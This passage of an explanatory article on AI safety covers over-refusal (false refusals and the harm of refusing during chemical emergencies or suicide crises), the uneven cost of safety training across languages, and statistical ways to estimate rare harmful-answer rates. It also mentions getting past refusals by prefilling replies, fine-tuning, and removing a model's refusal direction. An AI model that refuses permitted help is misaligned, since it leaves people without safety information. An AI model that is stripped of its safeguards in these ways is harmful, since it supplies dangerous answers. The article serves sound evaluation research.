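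Li and colleagues also invented a set of facts about drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden questions asked for a drug that would cause a given injury. They removed every passage that answered such a question but kept passages that listed side effects. When they wrote the start of the model's reply to get past its refusals, it still gave forbidden answers 31% of the time, because it could reverse what it had learned about side effects. A model can therefore learn a dangerous concept from ordinary facts even when its training text never states the concept in its dangerous form. Removing the side effects as well nearly eliminated forbidden answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety labels, the model gave forbidden answers 8% of the time and its accuracy on harmless questions was 75%.

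The protection depends on who controls the model. If outsiders can fine-tune it freely and change how it generates text, fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 79.5%.

None of these three studies tested rare concepts. Maini and colleagues came close by using infini-gram to count harmful phrases from 14 categories in their pretraining text. A researcher could compare such counts with refusal rates for individual concepts, since the text and the models are public.

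The labels may also be wrong for rare concepts, because the fairly small classifiers that assign them, like judge models, may not recognize an obscure poison. If a classifier labels a passage about that poison as safe, the larger model learns during pretraining that the poison is harmless, so specialists should check a sample of these labels too.

### Who loses helpfulness to safety training

False refusals are the most visible drawback of these remedies. Safety training can also make a model's answers to harmless questions less helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter measured both effects and compared them across languages in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026).

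For each of four open models, they compared the released version with an altered copy. In the copy, someone had removed the refusal direction from the parameters, so that it hardly ever refused. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and judged only how helpful they were. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost in language *L* as

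cost<sub>*L*</sub> = how often the judge prefers the altered copy's answer

and then subtract the English cost to find the extra cost to speakers of other languages. The judge's ratings are weighted by the size of the difference, and a tie counts as half.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 points |
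| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

The paper concludes that speakers of other languages are consistently worse off than English speakers. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama, and Qwen3 shows the opposite.

The word "cost" can also be misleading, because 50% on this scale means that the two versions are equally helpful. At 36.8%, the judge still preferred the released Gemma most of the time. Removing the refusal direction damages a model somewhat, which lowers the measured cost in every language. On average, the released versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave answers at least as good as the altered copies' in every language, though their advantage was smaller outside English.

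The researchers checked whether the damage explains the differences between languages. On 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared (−0.1 points) and Gemma's shrank to 6.2 points. The alteration could therefore account for up to a third of Gemma's gap. The rest seems to depend on prompts that sound dangerous.

They also trained two small Qwen3 models from the same base, one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. The loss of helpfulness was again largest in English (57.9%, against 41.6% in four other languages). This confirms the pattern for Qwen3, but not the larger losses outside English in Gemma and Qwen2.5. It also fits the coverage view, since all the safety examples were in English.

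The full results also include French and Ukrainian. Ukrainian had the largest gap, about 27 points above English in Gemma. Gemma's gap also grew as languages became rarer, from about 17 points in the three languages the paper calls high-resource to 24 in the two it calls low-resource. Llama didn't follow this pattern. Its highest figure was in French, at about 60%, which means a real loss of helpfulness. The paper suggests that Llama does well in Thai because Meta officially supports it, but Meta supports French too. No language in the study is as rare as Yoruba or Hausa.

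In Gemma, safety training reduced unsafe answers by 78 points in English and by 76 to 79 points in the other five languages, so the evidence that most of the languages get less protection is weak. Yoon and colleagues nonetheless describe them as getting both less protection and less help.

The paper gives no single figure for the share of the loss that didn't come from explicit refusals, but its refusal counts allow a rough estimate. Across the three sets of prompts, safety training raised the refusal rate about 9 points more in the other five languages than in English for Gemma, and about 5 points more for Qwen2.5. Each extra refusal can change the outcome of at most one comparison, so refusals explain at most 9 points of Gemma's 19-point gap and 5 points of Qwen2.5's 11-point gap. At least half of the gap must come from less helpful answers that weren't refusals.

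The share of Gemma's gap that comes from refusals depends on the prompts. Refusals account for most of it on the prompts closest to real harm. On XSTest, refusals rose by only 1 point more than in English, while the cost rose by 14.

When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred answers with more usable steps or wider coverage. Part of this is a preference for length. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. Some missing details have little to do with safety. In the paper's example about testing security cameras, the released model left out steps such as keeping a record of the results.

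When the judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese both picked a winner, they chose the same one 88% to 93% of the time.

A developer can check any of the remedies above with the same comparison, using the model from before the remedy in place of the altered copy. Asking both models harmless questions about rare substances would show whether the remedy had made the model answer more vaguely as well as refuse more often.

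### A choice between two remedies

In this invented example, a model gives harmful help in response to 12% of harmful requests about obscure chemicals and refuses 4% of harmless ones. Each month it gets 1,000 harmful requests of this kind and 100,000 harmless ones, so it gives 120 harmful answers and 4,000 false refusals. The developer can afford one remedy and has tried both on a copy of the model, holding back some chemicals from the training data:

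| Invented result | Targeted examples | Training on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, chemicals in the examples | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful help, other chemicals | 10% | 5% |
| False refusals | 5% | 7% |

Targeted examples work better for the chemicals they mention, while reasons work equally well for all of them. If a share *c* of the harmful requests is about chemicals in the examples, the number of harmful answers each month with targeted examples is

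1,000 × [0.01*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*)]

Training on reasons leaves 50 harmful answers whatever *c* is. The two are equal when *c* is 5/9, or about 56%.

If the developer's list covers 70% of harmful requests, training on targeted examples leaves 37 harmful answers and adds 1,000 false refusals. Training on reasons leaves 50 harmful answers and adds 3,000 false refusals, so targeted examples are better on both measures.

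If the list covers only 30%, targeted examples leave 73 harmful answers. Training on reasons prevents 23 more but causes 2,000 more false refusals, about 87 for each additional harmful answer prevented. Whether that is justified depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do.

The developer can estimate *c* from past requests, but should not use the requests that supplied the list, because they would overstate its coverage. For example, a list compiled from January's requests could be checked against February's. If the chemicals people ask about keep changing, *c* will fall over time, and the developer's original choice may no longer be right.

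## Deciding what to do about rare inputs with severe consequences

A developer should accept more false refusals to prevent a harmful answer when that answer could do more damage. An average safety score doesn't measure severity, and rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, ten of which (0.1%) concern obscure poisons, and a model gives harmful answers to five of the ten. Those five add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If that rate is around 2%, its standard error is about 0.14 points, so the increase would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

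Expected harm is a better measure, and a tester can calculate it separately for each class of input:

expected harm = number of inputs × failure rate × severity

In this invented example, severity is relative to that of one insult:

| Class | Inputs a day | Failure rate | Severity | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 100,000 | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Obscure poisons | 100 | 50% | 1,000 | 50,000 |

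The poisons account for 0.1% of the inputs and 98% of the expected harm. Severity is usually the least certain of the three numbers, but even a large error in it may not change the ranking. Here, a harmful answer about poison would have to be 50 times less severe than estimated for the two classes to have equal expected harm.

### What zero failures can rule out

In a rare class, a tester may see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

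upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a model is tested on 300 inputs from a class and never fails, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that class is about 1%. If the class gets 1,000 inputs a day, there could still be about ten failures a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out more than one a year takes about 1.1 million.

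Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, sum up the problem as "zero is not a rate". They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write a line of code securely. Typically, neither the original nor the retrained model produced any insecure code in 2,000 attempts, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

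The limit is also too low if the trials aren't independent. Ten wordings for each of 30 poisons may count as only 30 independent trials, not 300, which raises the limit to nearly 10%. If the judge recognizes only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests to see how many more failures repeated sampling would reveal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

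The chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer is its elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. They convert each probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

For the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. This means that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

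Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its previous value. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which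 takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change it a lot. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a popular chatbot may get millions of times as many.

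Other methods estimate a single small probability by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. This is called importance sampling. If *x* is a sample from an altered distribution *q*, and *P* is the original distribution, then

failure rate = average of [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered model fails 20% of the time, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original's failure rate is then 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%.

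In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the idea to very small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the token did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. But a search can't produce an estimate if it finds no triggering input. The experiment also used artificial inputs and single-token outputs, which makes it very different from a conversation about poison.

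Angell and colleagues brought importance sampling closer to real use by keeping the request fixed, pushing a model's activations towards harmful answers, and then correcting the estimate for the push. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million. The riskiest rewording raised it to 28%. If ordinary rewording can change the risk this much, a low estimate for a famous poison is weak evidence that the risk is also low for an obscure one.

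Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more common by reversing the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities. They measure the altered model's failure rate and extrapolate to the original model's. With about 1,000 labelled answers for each altered model, 37 of their 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. When they used importance sampling on the same answers instead, one estimate was nearly 80 times too low because the altered model didn't produce the kinds of failure that the original did. Estimates for rare concepts could be too low for the same reason if the altered model becomes unsafe mainly about common ones. The evidence so far comes from one model writing short pieces of code.

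*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without an altered model. The method pauses the model partway through writing, copies the partial answers that seem headed for a failure and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining answers to keep the total probability the same. For example, if one of eight equally weighted partial answers looks risky, the method could replace it with four copies that each have a weight of 1/32 instead of 1/8. Four of the other seven would continue, with a weight of 7/32 each. Poor predictions of which answers are risky make the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average.

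For severe harms, underestimating the probability is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The paper's own method usually did better when both errors were weighted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A cautious tester might therefore prefer the older method.

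*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst behaviour in deployment.

Most of these methods need a model's weights or token probabilities. A company that uses a closed model through an online service would have to rely on the developer's estimates or on repeated sampling.

### When the test leaves out the rare class

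None of these methods can estimate the failure rate for a class of input that is missing from the test. Suppose 0.1% of real inputs concern obscure poisons and 5% of those lead to harmful answers, while other inputs fail once in a million. The overall failure rate is

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.0001% ≈ 0.0051%

A test without the poisons would give 0.0001%, which is about 51 times too low, and adding more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't help. A random sample of 1,000 real inputs would also contain no poisons 37% of the time (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>).

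Developers can reduce the problem by testing with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecast failure rates differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mostly because the test environment did not match the real one.

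Even real conversations may contain too few examples of the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The tester can do the same for a known rare class by writing prompts about it, measuring the failure rate on those prompts, and multiplying that rate by the class's share of real inputs, as in the equation above.

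Unknown classes are harder, but a tester can estimate how common they are. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the share of future mentions that will be of items missing from a sample is roughly

items that appear exactly once / all mentions in the sample

If a sample of real conversations contains 10,000 mentions of chemicals, and 150 chemicals appear exactly once, about 1.5% of future mentions will be of chemicals that are not in the sample. The estimate doesn't show which chemicals these are or how dangerous they might be.

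### When a refusal does the harm

Most people who ask about a dangerous substance want to stay safe. If there has been a chemical leak, the right answer is a correct warning, and refusing to answer could injure someone.

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether six older models could help emergency crews with hazardous chemicals. GPT-4o did best, but its advice scored only 52.7% against an official emergency guidebook, and it scored 63.9% on safety exam questions. Models often left out numbers such as evacuation distances or gave values far too high. GPT-4o's average error was twice the correct value. The models converted between structured chemical names and formulas correctly 91.7% of the time on average, but only 60.5% when the task involved common names or shipping numbers, which emergency crews are more likely to have.

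Newer models have trouble with chemical names too. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Depending on the model, they got 44.5% to 78.8% of translations from common names into systematic names right, and 29.4% to 56.6% of translations into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. On separate questions about chemical properties, reasoning models scored about 90% and the others about 76%. The test didn't measure whether a less familiar name makes a model miss a hazard, but a model that connects a name with the wrong compound could give the wrong warning.

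Bromide poisoning is a once familiar danger that has become obscure. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* reports that doctors knew it well in the early 20th century, when many people took bromide drugs. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell what advice he got. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide but no specific health warning. A test made up of malicious requests would leave out a question about replacing salt, because the person asking intends no harm.

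Crisis support in a small language has the same problem. Someone who writes in Igala about wanting to die needs a reply that they can understand, that takes the danger seriously, and that directs them to help available where they live. An American helpline number would be useless to someone in Nigeria. A tester who counts any refusal as safe would give a perfect score to a model that declines to discuss suicide. Speakers of the language should instead check whether the reply recognizes the danger, makes sense and gives a contact that works. Developers may have little material to train or test on, since the audit described earlier found no natively written examples about self-harm even in Hausa or Swahili.

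### Whether weak knowledge limits the harm

A model that knows little about an obscure poison can't give much useful help to a poisoner. To include this in the calculation, a tester can split the failure rate in two:

expected harm = number of inputs × share not refused × share of those answers that would work × severity

Some evidence suggests that weak knowledge limits harm. The older models in *ChemSafetyBench* did little better than guessing on many questions about chemicals. On the hard, multi-step questions in *ChemInsight*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.8% and human experts 36.3%.

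But this protection weakens as models improve. Suppose a model answers 20% of requests about obscure poisons, and 10% of its answers would work. If its successor refuses just as often but 80% of its answers would work, the expected harm is eight times as high. Strong models already store most of the rare Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested, and web search can supply others. A model can also recognize a compound and still fail to refuse, as GPT-5.5 did with newer drug-like compounds.

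A deployer who relies on a model's ignorance therefore needs to repeat the test for every new model and every new search tool. Ignorance can also harm someone who needs a warning, because the model may not know enough to give one.

### The deployer's options

A company that offers a model to the public has five main options for a rare class of input:

| Option | What speaks for it | Evidence it needs |
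|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | Users keep full access at no extra cost | An upper limit on expected harm, including harm from bad warnings |
| Test more | The current estimate is too uncertain to choose | Enough independent prompts and a judge that knows the subject |
| Add a dedicated classifier | The class is easy to describe and the main model can stay as it is | Detection and false alarm rates on names left out of the classifier's training |
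| Route to a person | The right answer depends on judgement or local knowledge | Proof that reviewers do better than the model and reply in time |
| Restrict answers | One failure could be catastrophic | The share of harmless inputs and what users would do without an answer |

The deployer should decide whether to accept the risk based on the upper limit of the failure rate. Zero failures in 300 trials may be good enough if the worst result is a rude answer, but not if ten failures a day could kill someone.

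More testing is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. If even one failure a year is unacceptable and the class gets 1,000 inputs a day, the deployer would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure. Adding protection first and then running a smaller test to check that the protection works is probably more sensible.

A classifier for a rare class can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service gets one million inputs a day, and 1,000 of them are about obscure poisons. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag about 5,900 inputs a day, of which only about 15% would be about poisons. Reviewing each flagged input for five minutes would take about 490 hours of work a day. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would cut this to about 117 hours.

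A classifier can also fail on the same inputs as the model. If the model fails on 1% of the 1,000 daily inputs and the classifier independently misses 10%, harmful answers fall from ten a day to one. But if both miss the same obscure names, the number could stay close to ten. The deployer should therefore test the classifier on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

Human review works only if the reviewer has the right knowledge and responds in time. An English-speaking reviewer with a translation tool may do no better than the model on a message in Igala about suicide. During a chemical leak, even a short wait could be dangerous, so the model might give basic safety advice while the user waits for a specialist.

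Restricting answers has a cost that depends on who is asking. In another invented example, ten of 1,000 daily inputs about a toxic chemical come from people who want to hurt someone, and 990 come from people who may have been exposed to it. A harmful answer has a severity of 100, and leaving an exposed person without a correct warning has a severity of 5. The unrestricted model helps five of the ten and gives bad warnings to 5% of the others:

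| Policy | Harmful help | Missing or bad warnings | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 × 100 | 49.5 × 5 | 747.5 |
| Refuse everything about the chemical | 0 | 990 × 5 | 4,950 |
| Give warnings and first aid only | 1 × 100 | 49.5 × 5 | 347.5 |

Refusing everything is the worst policy here. It would be better than no restriction only if the severity of a harmful answer were above about 940, and better than giving just warnings and first aid only if the severity were above about 4,700.
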